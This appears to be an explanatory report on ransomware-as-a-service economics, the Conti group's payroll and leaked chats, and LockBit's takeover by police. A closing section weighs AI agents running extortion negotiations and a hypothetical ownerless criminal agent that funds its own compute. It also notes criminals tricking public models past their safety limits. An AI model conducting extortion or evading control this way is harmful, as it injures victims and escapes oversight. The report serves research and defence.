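# Crime-as-a-service, ransomware affiliates and autonomous AI agents

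## How crime is bought and sold as a service

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of one step of a crime to other criminals. For example, a fraudster who needs thousands of phone numbers can rent them instead of collecting SIM cards. In October 2025, police from Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Finland arrested seven Latvians who had built a business renting out such numbers. According to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly assessment of online crime by the EU police agency Europol, the group ran at least 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards), and people used its numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts. The crimes that followed included phishing, extortion and migrant smuggling.

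Ransomware has left more evidence than any other trade in crime as a service. It is malware that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can charge for the key. By 2013, the criminals behind CryptoLocker had a working business that combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. Since about 2018, attackers have moved from single computers to whole company networks, where they can demand more. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

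Many of these brands are ransomware-as-a-service schemes. A core group, the operator, supplies ransomware to attackers, called affiliates, who share each ransom with the operator. Other criminals also supply the affiliates. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes an attack as a series of functions, each of which can be performed by a different criminal who sells the result to the next.

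### One attack and its suppliers

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a parts manufacturer with a few hundred staff installs a pirated program on her laptop. The program contains an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and session cookies (the small files that keep a browser logged in). The thief sells the stolen data as a "log", alongside thousands of others. At this point, nobody has chosen the manufacturer as a target. The NCSC says most ransomware incidents result from criminals gathering access in bulk and only later picking out the victims worth extorting. Europol lists access brokers, ransomware affiliates and fraudsters among the customers for infostealers.

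Criminals can also pay to have machines infected. A loader is malware that installs other malware, and its operators often charge a fee per machine. Smokeloader's customers paid this way and used the infected machines for purposes ranging from recording keystrokes to deploying ransomware. Police disrupted Smokeloader in Operation Endgame, a long-running campaign that Europol coordinates.

The manufacturer's login next goes to an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the way in. A broker does not need to deploy ransomware or speak to victims. Aleksei Volkov of St Petersburg worked as a broker for the Yanluowang ransomware group and others between July 2021 and November 2022. According to CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison*, a US federal court sentenced him to 81 months in prison for his part in dozens of attacks that cost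 victims more than $9 million.

The price of access to a victim's systems depends on the victim's sector, size, revenue and location, and on whether the buyer gets exclusive access, according to Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a summary of the police agency's 2025 assessment. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime-prevention firm whose data Chainalysis used, found that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. The training institute SANS gives an average asking price of about $671 for 2025, which is consistent with that decline.

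An affiliate buys the login. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023), a study of leaked chats from Conti, a ransomware group with a payroll, describes the affiliate as the person who compromises the victim, runs the ransomware and usually negotiates with the victim. The affiliate does much of this through the affiliate panel, a website for building ransomware, talking to victims and tracking payments. At the manufacturer, the affiliate copies contracts and staff records, encrypts the servers and leaves a note with a link to a chat.

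The operator maintains the ransomware, the panel and the leak site, where it publishes data stolen from victims who do not pay. It also processes the ransom, but it has not accessed the manufacturer's network. Europol thinks attackers come to operators largely because storing stolen data and running a leak site take so many resources. Operators compete for affiliates by offering more services. Qilin, one of the dominant ransomware programmes of 2025, added a way to knock a victim's website offline. A rival, DragonForce, announced a service that analyses an affiliate's stolen files and drafts call scripts and letters to put pressure on the victim.

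If the manufacturer pays, someone has to turn traceable cryptocurrency into money that a criminal can spend. Launderers use mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide who owns which, and bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another. In November 2025, police in Zurich seized the servers of Cryptomixer, which had mixed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016 for ransomware groups, drug dealers and card fraudsters. Criminals sometimes skip this step. Gray and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that a large share of the Conti group's transactions went to exchanges likely to check their customers' identities.

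Groups that Europol calls closed, such as Cl0p and Play, write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out their own attacks. They buy little from other criminals, so their names seldom turn up in seized or leaked records, and the evidence is best for the groups that trade most. Police go after suppliers because many criminals depend on the same ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes Chainalysis as saying that ransomware affiliates, scammers and state-linked hackers now share hosting, proxy networks and loaders, so the loss of one supplier can hurt all of them at once.

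### Double extortion

The affiliate in the example copied the manufacturer's files before encrypting them, a tactic called double extortion. The victim pays both for the decryption key and for a promise that the attacker will not publish the data. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025), a study of a leaked affiliate panel, explains that a company with good backups can do without the key but still faces the threat of publication.

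Europol finds that firms are better prepared to lose data than to have it published, and that many are now more willing to pay to keep stolen data private than to pay for a decryption key. Some groups steal data without encrypting it. As examples, the NCSC gives a logistics company, which is a good target for encryption because it cannot work without its data, and a healthcare provider, which attackers can extort just by threatening patients' privacy. Attackers may add pressure by phoning staff, sending floods of email and attacking the victim's website.

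Victims can test decryption, but nobody can show that every copy of a stolen file is gone. The attackers whose chats Castaño and colleagues read offered to unlock a few sample files, though some victims who went on to use the full decryptor complained that it failed. In one of the chats, a victim of a different group, RansomHub, was puzzled to be dealing with LockBit. The affiliate explained that he had changed groups and brought the data with him. An operator's promise to delete data therefore depends on the affiliate's honesty, and experts told The Record that criminals often break such promises.

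Leak sites also distort the statistics. They list the victims who refused, so a count of names on them misses those who paid quickly.

### Three ways of charging

A criminal supplier can charge a one-off price, a subscription or a share of the proceeds. The pricing model determines who bears the loss when an attack fails, and neither party can sue the other.

Logs and network access usually sell for a one-off price, and fees per infected machine are also paid once. The seller keeps the money whether or not the buyer extorts anyone, but gets no share of any ransom. The buyer carries nearly all the risk, because the password may have changed since the sale, the network may belong to a firm that cannot pay a ransom, or the seller may have sold the same access twice.

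Criminals commonly rent infostealers and phishing kits (ready-made fake login pages) by subscription, so the seller's income does not depend on any one victim. Nathaniel Jones of the security firm Darktrace told The Record that even ransomware developers can now profit from subscriptions without extracting a ransom. The seller has to keep the service running on servers that police can find. The buyer has to pay even in bad months, and may lose the rest of the subscription in a takedown (a police or court action that seizes the service) or an exit scam, in which the operators disappear with their customers' money. Europol calls exit scams endemic on the specialised dark-web markets where much of this trade takes place, and has found administrators planning them in advance.

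Ransomware-as-a-service grew because operators take a share of each ransom, so an affiliate can start with very little money. Qilin lets affiliates keep 80 to 85% of each ransom. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received Conti ransoms and found that the money in 17 of them was immediately split into two exact portions. The group's own portion ranged from 5 to 40% and was most often 20%. LockBit, an affiliate programme that police later took over, also kept about a fifth. The operator earns nothing when a victim refuses to pay, and only 28% of victims paid in 2025. The operator and affiliate must also trust each other, because the operator processes the payments and could keep them all, while the affiliate knows the victim and could settle privately.

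Many deals combine payment methods. LockBit asks newcomers for about $500 for its latest version. CyberScoop reports that Volkov took flat fees or percentages, while ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that he charged up to $1,000 for access plus a percentage.

### A worked example

Suppose the affiliate paid the broker $1,000 for the manufacturer's login and split the ransom 80/20 with the operator. The figures are illustrative, except for the ransom in the middle column, which is the median payment Chainalysis found for 2025. The calculation leaves out the launderer's fee.

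| | Ransom of $1,000,000 | Ransom of $59,565 | No payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker (fixed price) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Operator (20%) | $200,000 | $11,913 | $0 |
| Affiliate (80%, less the access) | $799,000 | $46,652 | −$1,000 |

The broker's thousand dollars is 0.1% of the large ransom. The share is higher across the whole market because buyers also pay for access that never leads to a ransom. Chainalysis traced about $14 million to access brokers in 2025, or 1.7% of the $820 million in ransoms.

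A broker may earn more from a share of the ransom than from a fixed price if the ransom is large. A 5% share of the million-dollar ransom is $50,000, which beats the fixed price if more than one in fifty such logins ends in payment. At the median ransom, 5% is only $2,978, and more than a third of logins would have to end in payment. Only 28% of victims pay even after an attack, so the fixed price is better for a typical victim. This may explain deals like Volkov's, in which the broker gets a fee that makes up for ordinary victims' small ransoms, plus a percentage in case a victim is rich.

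For an affiliate, a million-dollar ransom would cover the cost of 800 logins, and a median ransom would cover 47. Access is cheap by comparison, so affiliates are more likely limited by the time and skill that each break-in and negotiation takes, which an AI system could reduce.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

People use "autonomous" for four arrangements that differ in who sets the goal, who owns the accounts and who keeps the money. The ransom chat with the manufacturer shows the differences.

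In the simplest case, the affiliate pastes the manufacturer's messages into a chatbot and asks for a firm reply in good English. The AI is a tool, and the criminal makes every decision. Evidence of this kind of use is plentiful. Europol, which draws on the investigations it supports, describes fraud rings that use AI for coding help and call scripts, and voice bots that screen large numbers of potential victims before a human takes over. It also reports that language models without the usual safety limits are for sale on the dark web, though many criminals simply trick public models into ignoring theirs.

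An affiliate could instead instruct an AI agent (an AI model connected to tools, which carries out many steps towards a goal) to get at least $500,000 out of the manufacturer, and leave it to run the conversation. The agent would choose the steps, but the affiliate would still set the goal and collect the ransom. Europol is unclear about how common this is. In its chapter on fraud, it calls agentic AI a "developing driver" of crime, but in its closing forecast it describes criminals as already using agents for entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement, without giving an example. Firmer evidence comes from individual attacks carried out by AI agents, such as JADEPUFFER.

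A criminal could rent out a negotiating service to many affiliates and have an AI agent answer the chats, handle complaints and collect the fees. Even if the owner did no daily work, they would still hold the wallet and the server account and be able to switch the agent off, and police could arrest them. The evidence for this arrangement is partial. Europol reports that ransomware operators are adding AI functions to attract affiliates, which is much less than letting an agent run the business. It also expects fraud networks to replace labour with an "autonomous digital workforce" in the coming years.

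Without an owner, the negotiating agent would have to keep the fees itself and spend them on the computing power it runs on. It would then be an ownerless agent, meaning one that no person or organisation controls and that must find its own computing power and money. Europol's assessment contains no example of one. The case for taking the idea seriously is inferred from how criminal services already earn, pay and cheat, and from what AI agents have shown they can do. The closing chapters examine whether such an agent could cover its costs and whether criminal customers would keep it running by paying it.

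## Conti, the ransomware group with a payroll

Conti was a ransomware operator that, between 2020 and 2022, shared ransoms with affiliates in the usual way but also kept dozens of programmers, testers and administrators on fixed wages. According to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026), attackers used its ransomware on more than 1,000 victims in 47 US states and 31 foreign countries. Ireland's national health service was one of the victims. Outsiders know how the group ran from day to day because someone with access to its internal chats turned against the group and leaked them.

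### The leak of February 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti posted a statement on its leak site that declared full support for the Russian government and threatened anyone who attacked Russia online. A few hours later it softened the wording, as the security firm Check Point Research recounts in *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022). On 27 February a Twitter account called ContiLeaks began posting links to the group's chat logs, source code and other files.

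Gray and colleagues attribute the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, describe the leaker as an apparent insider. Both descriptions could fit the same person, because the leaker still had access after the first release. The account posted fresh logs on 2 March, so Conti had not yet found how the leaker was getting in. In a smaller betrayal in August 2021, a disgruntled affiliate had posted the group's training materials and the addresses of some of its attack servers on a criminal forum.

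Most research uses logs from Jabber, a messaging system that Conti ran on its own server. Gray and colleagues counted 168,624 messages from 463 aliases between 21 June 2020 and 25 February 2022. A second set holds 88,110 posts from Rocket.Chat, where the hacking teams talked. The material appears to be genuine, because Bitcoin addresses in the chats match addresses that researchers had already tied to Conti, and gaps in the logs coincide with police action against the group.

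The leaked logs cover some periods much better than others. Cornell and colleagues, working from a slightly longer copy, found no messages between 16 November 2020 and 29 January 2021. Traffic fell from 789 messages a day in the summer of 2020 to 162 a day through most of 2021, and by those daily rates about 64% of the messages date from the first five months. In October 2021 a manager called Defender sent 139 copies of instructions for moving to a new chat server within four minutes, and the leaked logs do not include what staff wrote there. Researchers therefore have much more evidence about Conti in 2020 than in 2021, when it attacked Ireland.

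### Departments, hiring and wages

Conti's leader, who used the name Stern, decided what the group worked on, paid many of the salaries himself and managed most of the expenses. Some weeks he sent everyone messages asking what they were doing, and at other times he vanished for days. Under him, a member called Mango dealt with general problems, mostly between the programmers and the people who spread the malware, and paid part of the workforce. Krebs on Security (2022), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, describes departments with their own budgets and schedules. Coders wrote the malware, testers checked it against security products, administrators ran the servers, reverse engineers took other people's software apart to find weaknesses, and hackers broke into companies. Other staff negotiated with victims and researched their finances.

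Conti also had physical offices, at least two of them for staff who dealt directly with victims. A manager called Target looked after the offices, their equipment and their wage fund.

Conti's human resources department found recruits on ordinary Russian job sites. It was supposed to remove names from CVs so that managers would not know who their new programmers were, but it sometimes forgot to do so. Staff who brought in a coder earned a bonus equal to the recruit's second month's pay. Some recruits did not know what they were joining. When a programmer who built part of Trickbot, the malware Conti used to infect many of its victims, asked what his system was for, his manager told him that it analysed advertising. Stern explained to a colleague that coders often worked on a single module without seeing the whole, and that the group offered them a pay rise once they worked out what it was.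 He thought most saw no reason to leave by then.

Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, paid in Bitcoin on the 1st and the 15th. When Conti advertised a $2,000 job on criminal forums in July 2021, commenters said it was recruiting galley slaves, and Mango replied that good coders could earn $5,000 to $10,000. *Conti leaks*, an article by Patrick for the Australian news site The Nightly, gives typical pay as $10,000 to $20,000 a month, but Mango's own budget listed 81 people at a total of $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each.

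Negotiators and the people who researched victims worked on commission, at 0.5 to 1% of the ransom, while an affiliate on the usual terms would take 80%. Managers also fined staff for poor work and spent the fines on an employee-of-the-month award worth half a month's salary.

Each employee worked five days a week, on staggered shifts, so that someone was always there to fix the servers or answer a victim. The hackers were on call at all times, including at New Year. Many staff complained of working for days without a break, and low-paid workers left so often that Conti was constantly recruiting. The turnover is also visible in the message data. Cornell and colleagues found that the most active quarter of users appeared early in each period they studied, while new, less active users kept appearing until the end.

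Much of the work was dull. Antivirus products detect known malware, so Conti employed "crypters" to change how its programs looked without changing what they did. Testers then ran the altered files against antivirus software and sent back the ones it caught. Bentley, the manager in charge, told a new tester that Microsoft updated its built-in antivirus roughly every four hours, so the tests had to start again each time. He called the work "not difficult, but monotonous". Such repetitive, easily checked work looks suited to software, and JADEPUFFER and other attacks carried out by AI agents give some evidence of how much of it an agent could do.

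Conti's managers did not trust their own people. One of them, Reshaev, ordered a subordinate to check the network administrators' activity every week and install monitoring software on their computers. While moving a ransom, another employee noticed that the senior manager Tramp was watching him and asked why. Tramp said he could not fully trust people off the street who had never seen that kind of money, according to a later part of the same Krebs on Security series.

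### What the Bitcoin addresses show

Conti's salaries can be traced because staff asked for their pay in the chats and gave a Bitcoin address. Gray and colleagues extracted 666 addresses from the logs and read the ten messages before and after each mention to label the address's purpose. To check the labelling, three of them independently labelled the same random sample of 100 messages and reached substantial agreement. The team then used the public record of Bitcoin transactions to add up what each address had received.

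Ransoms were harder to find, because negotiations took place on the affiliate panel and only five ransom addresses came up in the chats. The researchers added 28 from Ransomwhere, a public database of ransom payments, and then went looking for more. They counted an address as a likely ransom payment if it met three conditions:

- Money from it had reached an address in the leaked chats, directly or through others.
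- The money had split at once into two parts, in a round proportion such as 20% and 80%.
- More than 99% of its funds had come from a reputable exchange or from one large, unidentified group of addresses.

The search turned up 75 more addresses. Gray and colleagues attributed those first used before March 2020 to Ryuk, an earlier ransomware that the same people ran, and the rest to Conti.

| Gray and colleagues' accounts | $ million |
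|---|---|
| Ransoms to addresses in the chats | 3.4 |
| Ransoms listed by Ransomwhere | 17.1 |
| Likely Conti ransoms | 57.4 |
| Likely Ryuk ransoms | 26.5 |
| **Total income** | **104.4** |
| Salaries | 21.9 |
| Addresses used for both salaries and reimbursements | 5.4 |
| Reimbursements | 3.8 |
| **Total expenses** | **31.2** |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The income total counts whole ransoms, and affiliates kept most of the money from many of them, so the difference between the totals is not the group's profit. The group's most common share was 20% for Conti and 35% for Ryuk. At those shares, it would have kept about $25 million of the income in the table, less than its expenses. Either a good deal of income is missing from the table, or the group usually kept far more than its most common share.

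The search conditions explain some of the gap. They find only ransoms that were split, yet nearly half of the known Conti addresses showed no split, perhaps because salaried hackers did the work and there was no affiliate to pay. They also miss ransoms whose proceeds never reached an address mentioned in the chats, and those from victims who bought their Bitcoin from less reputable sources. The total could also be too high, because $64.8 million of the $83.9 million in likely ransoms came from the unidentified group of addresses. Gray and colleagues suspect that this group belongs to a trading desk or to a firm that negotiates for victims. If they are wrong, more than three-quarters of the total is in doubt.

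The salary total also covers far more than ordinary wages. At the rate in Mango's budget, his 81 people would have cost about $2.9 million over the 20 months of the chats, roughly an eighth of the $21.9 million. The rest went to other teams and better-paid people. Addresses that Tramp claimed as his own received $1.2 million and Mango's received $470,000, though Gray and colleagues consider both sums incomplete.

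### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for Conti's size run from about 60 people to about 450. The low figures come from Mango, who counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. He was counting people then on salary, and Gray and colleagues think his team was only one part of the operation. German police put the Trickbot group, which ran Conti, at more than 100 members at times. Patrick's article on a study by criminologists at Deakin University in Australia gives the figure of 450, which is close to the number of accounts in the chat logs. Those accounts include affiliates and people who left after a few weeks, and one person could have several. The criminologists could identify the jobs of only 104 of them.

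Estimates of Conti's income differ. The FBI puts ransoms at more than $150 million by January 2022, while Chainalysis counted at least $180 million for 2021 alone. Both figures are minimums, so they can both be right. Patrick gives $250 million to $300 million for the group's whole life, up to mid-2022. Gray and colleagues found only $77.9 million for Conti without Ryuk. They published their method and addresses, which Chainalysis had not done for its total, so other researchers can check their figure.

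The largest sum comes from Chainalysis, which traced more than $300 million in ransom payments to the wallets of the man police identify as Stern, according to LeMagIT's *Ransomware : les bons comptes de l'ancien patron de Conti*. The money came from at least eight kinds of ransomware and goes back to 2017 or earlier, so the total is not a measure of Conti's revenue. Chainalysis treats it as his personal share, but he also paid the staff, so some of it may have gone to wages.

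### Unpaid bills

An attacker can use an infected computer only while it can reach a server for instructions. Conti rented these servers and their domain names, and it regularly forgot to pay for them. In September 2020 a junior employee, Carter, told Stern that he had missed the payment for a domain used by Anchor, one of the group's malware tools. He said that "it was abused" when he tried to renew it, which probably means that a complaint had got the domain blocked. He thought the group had lost the infected machines, any of which could have led to a company worth extorting.

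Krebs reports that messages like this appeared several times a week. In March 2021 the fund for servers, domains and software subscriptions was $1,240 short. In November 2021 Carter was out of money again and asked for $960 to pay for four servers, three subscriptions and 22 renewals.

The group could easily afford these sums. That same year it spent $60,000 on a licence for Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security, and half of that went to a legitimate company that bought the licence on its behalf. Managers treated missed payments as a disciplinary matter and once fined the person responsible $100. The problem may have started higher up, since money for small bills had to come from Stern or another manager, and Stern was often away. Conti had a payroll, offices and a personnel department, but nobody had automated the rent payments. An AI agent that had to pay for its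 own servers would also depend on small bills like these being paid.

### The break-up

Conti was in trouble before the leak. Stern went silent in the middle of January 2022, and the group had repeated problems with salaries over the following weeks. A few days before ContiLeaks appeared, someone called Frances told staff on Rocket.Chat to take two or three months off, because the bosses were missing and the group was attracting too much attention.

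Conti's attacks continued after the leak. Staff wiped servers and moved to other chat systems. Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) dates the removal of exposed servers to 2 March and a return to normal operations to 9 March. Conti stopped operating under that name by the middle of 2022, after a last big attack on the government of Costa Rica, although Check Point Research had expected the group to recover. BleepingComputer credits the leaks with speeding up the shutdown, which fits the sequence better than the leaks having caused it.

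Conti's members carried on in other gangs. BleepingComputer lists nine that they joined or founded, including Royal, Black Basta, Karakurt and LockBit. Earlier crews had also changed names. Members of the malware crew Dyre moved to Trickbot after police took Dyre down in 2015, and the managers of Ryuk moved to Conti in 2020. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New AIC research examines the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups* gives the average life of a ransomware group as 1.36 years, but figures like this may partly measure how long a name lasts.

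A US prosecution gives the best view of what became of Conti. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian living in Moscow, pressured victims who were slow to pay, in one case using children's health records. His group had a hierarchy, separate teams and, for a time, an office in St Petersburg, and its ransom notes used names including Conti, Karakurt, Royal and Akira. Between June 2021 and August 2023 it stole data from more than 54 companies, and victims paid it nearly $16 million, according to Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026). ITPro's *Ransomware negotiator sentenced for role in major cyber crime group* adds that former Conti leaders ran the group. Former Russian police officers in the group used government databases to vet recruits and intimidate critics, and its leaders avoided taxes and military service.

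Tramp went on to lead Black Basta, which had some of the same problems as Conti. Members argued over tactics and targets, and some left to start a rival group. In February 2025, someone leaked nearly 200,000 of Black Basta's chat messages, according to The Cipher Brief's *fighting back against the ransomware gangs*.

### Naming Stern

On 6 May 2022 the US State Department offered $10 million for information on Conti's members, and in August it asked about five in particular, including Tramp, Target and Reshaev but not Stern. In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned and named seven members of the Trickbot group. One was Vitaly Kovalev, a Russian whom the two governments identified as Bentley, a senior manager.

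In May 2025 Germany's federal police, the BKA, named the same man as Stern, the founder of Trickbot. Interpol has issued a notice asking police in other countries to find him. The two identifications are hard to reconcile with the chats, where Stern and Bentley appear as separate accounts with different jobs. Stern ran the whole group, and Bentley ran the tests against antivirus software. One man could have used both names, or other people may have shared an account. In July 2026 the European Union added Kovalev to its own sanctions list, with both Stern and Bentley among his aliases. He has not stood trial, and the BKA believes that he is in Russia.

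The people US courts have sentenced had left Russia or never lived there. Georgian police arrested Zolotarjovs, who got eight and a half years. Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian who had lived in Cork, got four years in September 2026. *Ukrainian national pleads guilty in connection with Conti ransomware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that he joined Conti in about September 2021 and worked on a loader. Prosecutors say he also broke into networks and stayed in ransomware until his arrest. Later that month, a court sentenced Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian arrested in Kyiv, to two years for his part in Ryuk. *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that Vardanyan's team took at least $15 million in ransoms.

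Vladislav Davankov, a deputy speaker of the Russian parliament, wrote in August 2025 that Kovalev had been his adviser for more than a year and described him as an entrepreneur who invested in medical technology, according to The Insider's *Alleged Trickbot hacker wanted by Germany served as adviser to deputy chair*. Davankov's party, New People, then put Kovalev on its list of candidates for the 2026 parliamentary election, but dropped him in July.

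## LockBit, the affiliate programme that police took over

LockBit first appeared in September 2019, and by 2022 it was the most widely used ransomware in the world. It relied on a large pool of affiliates, whereas Conti kept dozens of people on wages. In its indictment of LockBit's alleged leader, the US Department of Justice (2024) says the programme attacked at least 2,500 victims in nearly 120 countries and took at least $500 million in ransoms. In February 2024, British police and their partners took over its systems. In May 2025, someone hacked the panel LockBit built after the takeover and published its database. Researchers can therefore use LockBit's own records to compare the programme before and after the takeover.

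### How LockBit won affiliates and kept them

Most operators collect the ransom and then pay the affiliate, but a LockBit affiliate gave the victim a Bitcoin address, received the whole ransom and then sent LockBit its cut, normally 20%. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts abroad, lists this among the ways LockBit attracted affiliates.

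LockBit protected its share of ransoms by keeping control of decryption. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from the leaked panel. Affiliates could not unlock a victim's files, even as a test, and had to send samples to the administrator, who often took hours to return them. After the victim paid, the affiliate had to send the commission before the administrator would join the chat and hand over the decryption tool. An affiliate who kept the whole ransom would have left a paying victim with locked files, which would worry only an affiliate who wanted to keep extorting people under the LockBit name. The system also gave LockBit less leverage over affiliates who only threatened to publish stolen data, because their victims needed no decryption tool.

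According to CISA, LockBit's affiliate panel had a point-and-click interface that people with little technical skill could use. An affiliate entered a target's details and received a "build", a copy of the ransomware made for that target. LockBit also gave affiliates StealBit, a tool for copying files out of a victim's network.

The panel also let LockBit's leader supervise affiliates. Prosecutors allege that he kept lists of each affiliate's victims, read and sometimes joined the negotiations, and demanded identity documents from some affiliates. *Unveiling the Fallout* (2024), a report by Trend Micro, a security firm that worked with the police, describes a field for the person who had referred each newcomer. LockBit probably used it to trace a security problem back to whoever had vouched for the person responsible. LockBit stored all of this on its own servers, where police later found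 it.

The programme's spokesman on criminal forums used the name LockBitSupp. He disparaged rival groups, paid $1,000 to people who got LockBit logo tattoos, and offered a reward to anyone who could uncover his identity. He also gave interviews while other groups were avoiding attention. LockBit had rules about whom affiliates could attack but enforced them loosely. It claimed to have expelled one affiliate for attacking a children's hospital, but that affiliate went on to build 127 more attacks.

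LockBit also grew by taking in affiliates from groups that had shut down or been disrupted. The ransomware groups DarkSide and Avaddon shut down in May and June 2021, as LockBit was launching its second version, and many affiliates joined. Two usernames on LockBit's later affiliate list, Finn and Stanton, match aliases from the Conti circle, and Finn joined a month after Conti shut down. In December 2023, police disrupted ALPHV, LockBit's largest competitor, and LockBitSupp publicly invited its affiliates to join him. Trend Micro counted 20 new accounts that month, compared with 173 over the previous 18 months, an average of fewer than ten a month.

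### Operation Cronos

At about 8 pm London time on 19 February 2024, LockBit's dark-web sites stopped working. An hour later they came back with a notice that Britain's National Crime Agency controlled them. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* (2024) explains that the agency had infiltrated LockBit's network during Operation Cronos, a covert investigation with the FBI and partners from nine other countries.

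The agency now held the system affiliates used to build and run their attacks, the leak site, the source code and a large store of records. Its partners seized StealBit's servers in three countries and took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates. The Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world’s most harmful ransomware criminals* counts 34 servers in eight countries, perhaps because that figure includes some of LockBit's own. Police also arrested two people, in Poland and Ukraine, and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They recovered over 1,000 decryption keys at first and over 2,500 by May, and offered them to victims.

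Affiliates who tried to log in to the panel found a personal message from the police. The police blamed "Lockbitsupp and their flawed infrastructure" and said officers might be in touch "very soon", according to screenshots that Infosecurity Magazine quoted. Affiliates could also see that police had their usernames and chats with victims.

Police kept the design of the leak site, where LockBit had used countdown clocks to threaten victims. They put the clocks next to their own announcements, which included indictments, decryption help and screenshots of the panel. One clock counted down to a disclosure about LockBitSupp, who responded by doubling the reward for his identity to $20 million. When the clock ran out, police did not name him but hinted that he had been talking to them. Many forum users found this an anticlimax, but within an hour people on Telegram were calling him a snitch.

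Prosecutors later alleged that LockBit's leader contacted law enforcement shortly after the takeover and offered his services in return for the identities of his competitors, asking for "the names of my enemies". If that is true, he was willing to inform on other criminals while assuring his own affiliates that they were safe with him.

In February the agency said the servers also held data stolen from some victims who had paid to have it deleted, and by May it had concluded that LockBit did not routinely delete data after payment. It also found many cases in which the decryption tool had failed and nobody had helped the victim. LockBit's affiliates had promised both deletion and decryption in return for payment, so the findings gave future victims a reason not to pay any of them.

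On 7 May 2024 the National Crime Agency identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. It announced in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that Britain, the United States and Australia had imposed sanctions on him. The United States also charged him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Prosecutors allege that his share of the ransoms was at least $100 million and that he spent some of it on running the programme.

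Computer Weekly's *Unmasked* reports that in October 2024 the agency also identified a LockBit affiliate as a prominent member of Evil Corp, an older Russian cybercrime group. The US Department of Justice charged Rostislav Panev, a Russian and Israeli national, with developing LockBit's software, after investigators found StealBit's source code and login details for the panel in an online repository.

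### Affiliates who earned nothing

The seized records cover June 2022 to February 2024. In that time, affiliates used LockBit to build more than 7,000 attacks, and at least 2,110 victims entered some kind of negotiation. The National Crime Agency identified 194 affiliates. Of these, 148 built at least one attack and 119 negotiated with a victim. The agency found no sign that 39 of the 119 ever received a ransom, and the 75 who never negotiated also appear to have earned nothing.

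Up to 114 affiliates therefore made no money from LockBit, although the agency says they had paid thousands to join. About 80, or two in five, were paid at least once. That number could be a little higher, because the records would not show an affiliate who settled with a victim privately. Failed affiliates cost LockBit very little because they did their own work and bought their own access, and LockBit earned their joining fees even if they never attacked anyone.

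### The panel that leaked in 2025

In December 2024, LockBitSupp opened a cheaper entry tier, the "lite panel". He charged $777 to join, payable in Bitcoin or in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, and promised recruits that they could sign up in five minutes. The panel generated a separate payment address for each applicant, so recruiting took little manual work. Decryption still depended on the administrator, and victims sometimes waited until the next day for him to come online.

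On 7 May 2025, a year to the day after police named Khoroshev, a hacker replaced the panel with the message "Don't do crime CRIME IS BAD xoxo from Prague" and released its database. The records run from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. LockBitSupp said that the leak affected only an insignificant part of his operation. The data look genuine. Gray and colleagues matched the commission payments to transactions on the Bitcoin blockchain, and found records for 29 of the 39 organisations that LockBit named on its leak site in the same period. Some entries are missing, in clusters that suggest someone deleted them.

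Castaño and colleagues found 75 user accounts in the database. LockBit had labelled 62 of them "newbie", five "verified", four "pentester" (slang for a hacker who breaks into networks) and one "scammer". It stored everyone's passwords unencrypted, and some were as weak as "Lockbit123". At least seven usernames resembled those on the list of affiliates that police had published in 2024, which the researchers take as a sign that old affiliates had come back. This evidence is weak, because most names on the police list were common first names.

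The $777 fee brought in little. The database marked 72 accounts as having paid, and these plus one more registration should have brought in about $57,000. Gray and colleagues found only $9,449 on the Bitcoin blockchain. Payments in Monero, which they could not see, explain part of the gap, but only 10 of the 43 affiliates who registered with a Bitcoin address had visibly paid. LockBit may have waived or postponed the other fees. ITPro's *LockBit data dump reveals a treasure trove of intel* cites a similar estimate of $10,000 to $11,000 for the whole period, whereas LockBitSupp had boasted on a forum of $100,000 a month.

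The database also held 208 negotiation chats, many of which no victim had ever joined. Some had visitors for long periods, probably researchers checking for new messages. Castaño and colleagues analysed 51 chats to see whether affiliates followed a common script. They used a language model to group the attackers' messages by meaning, then charted which topics tended to follow which. Prices, deadlines, test decryptions, threats and waiting for the decryption tool recurred, and they conclude that affiliates shared a playbook. Some of the similarity arose because the panel opened every chat with the same message and the same administrator had to decrypt the samples.

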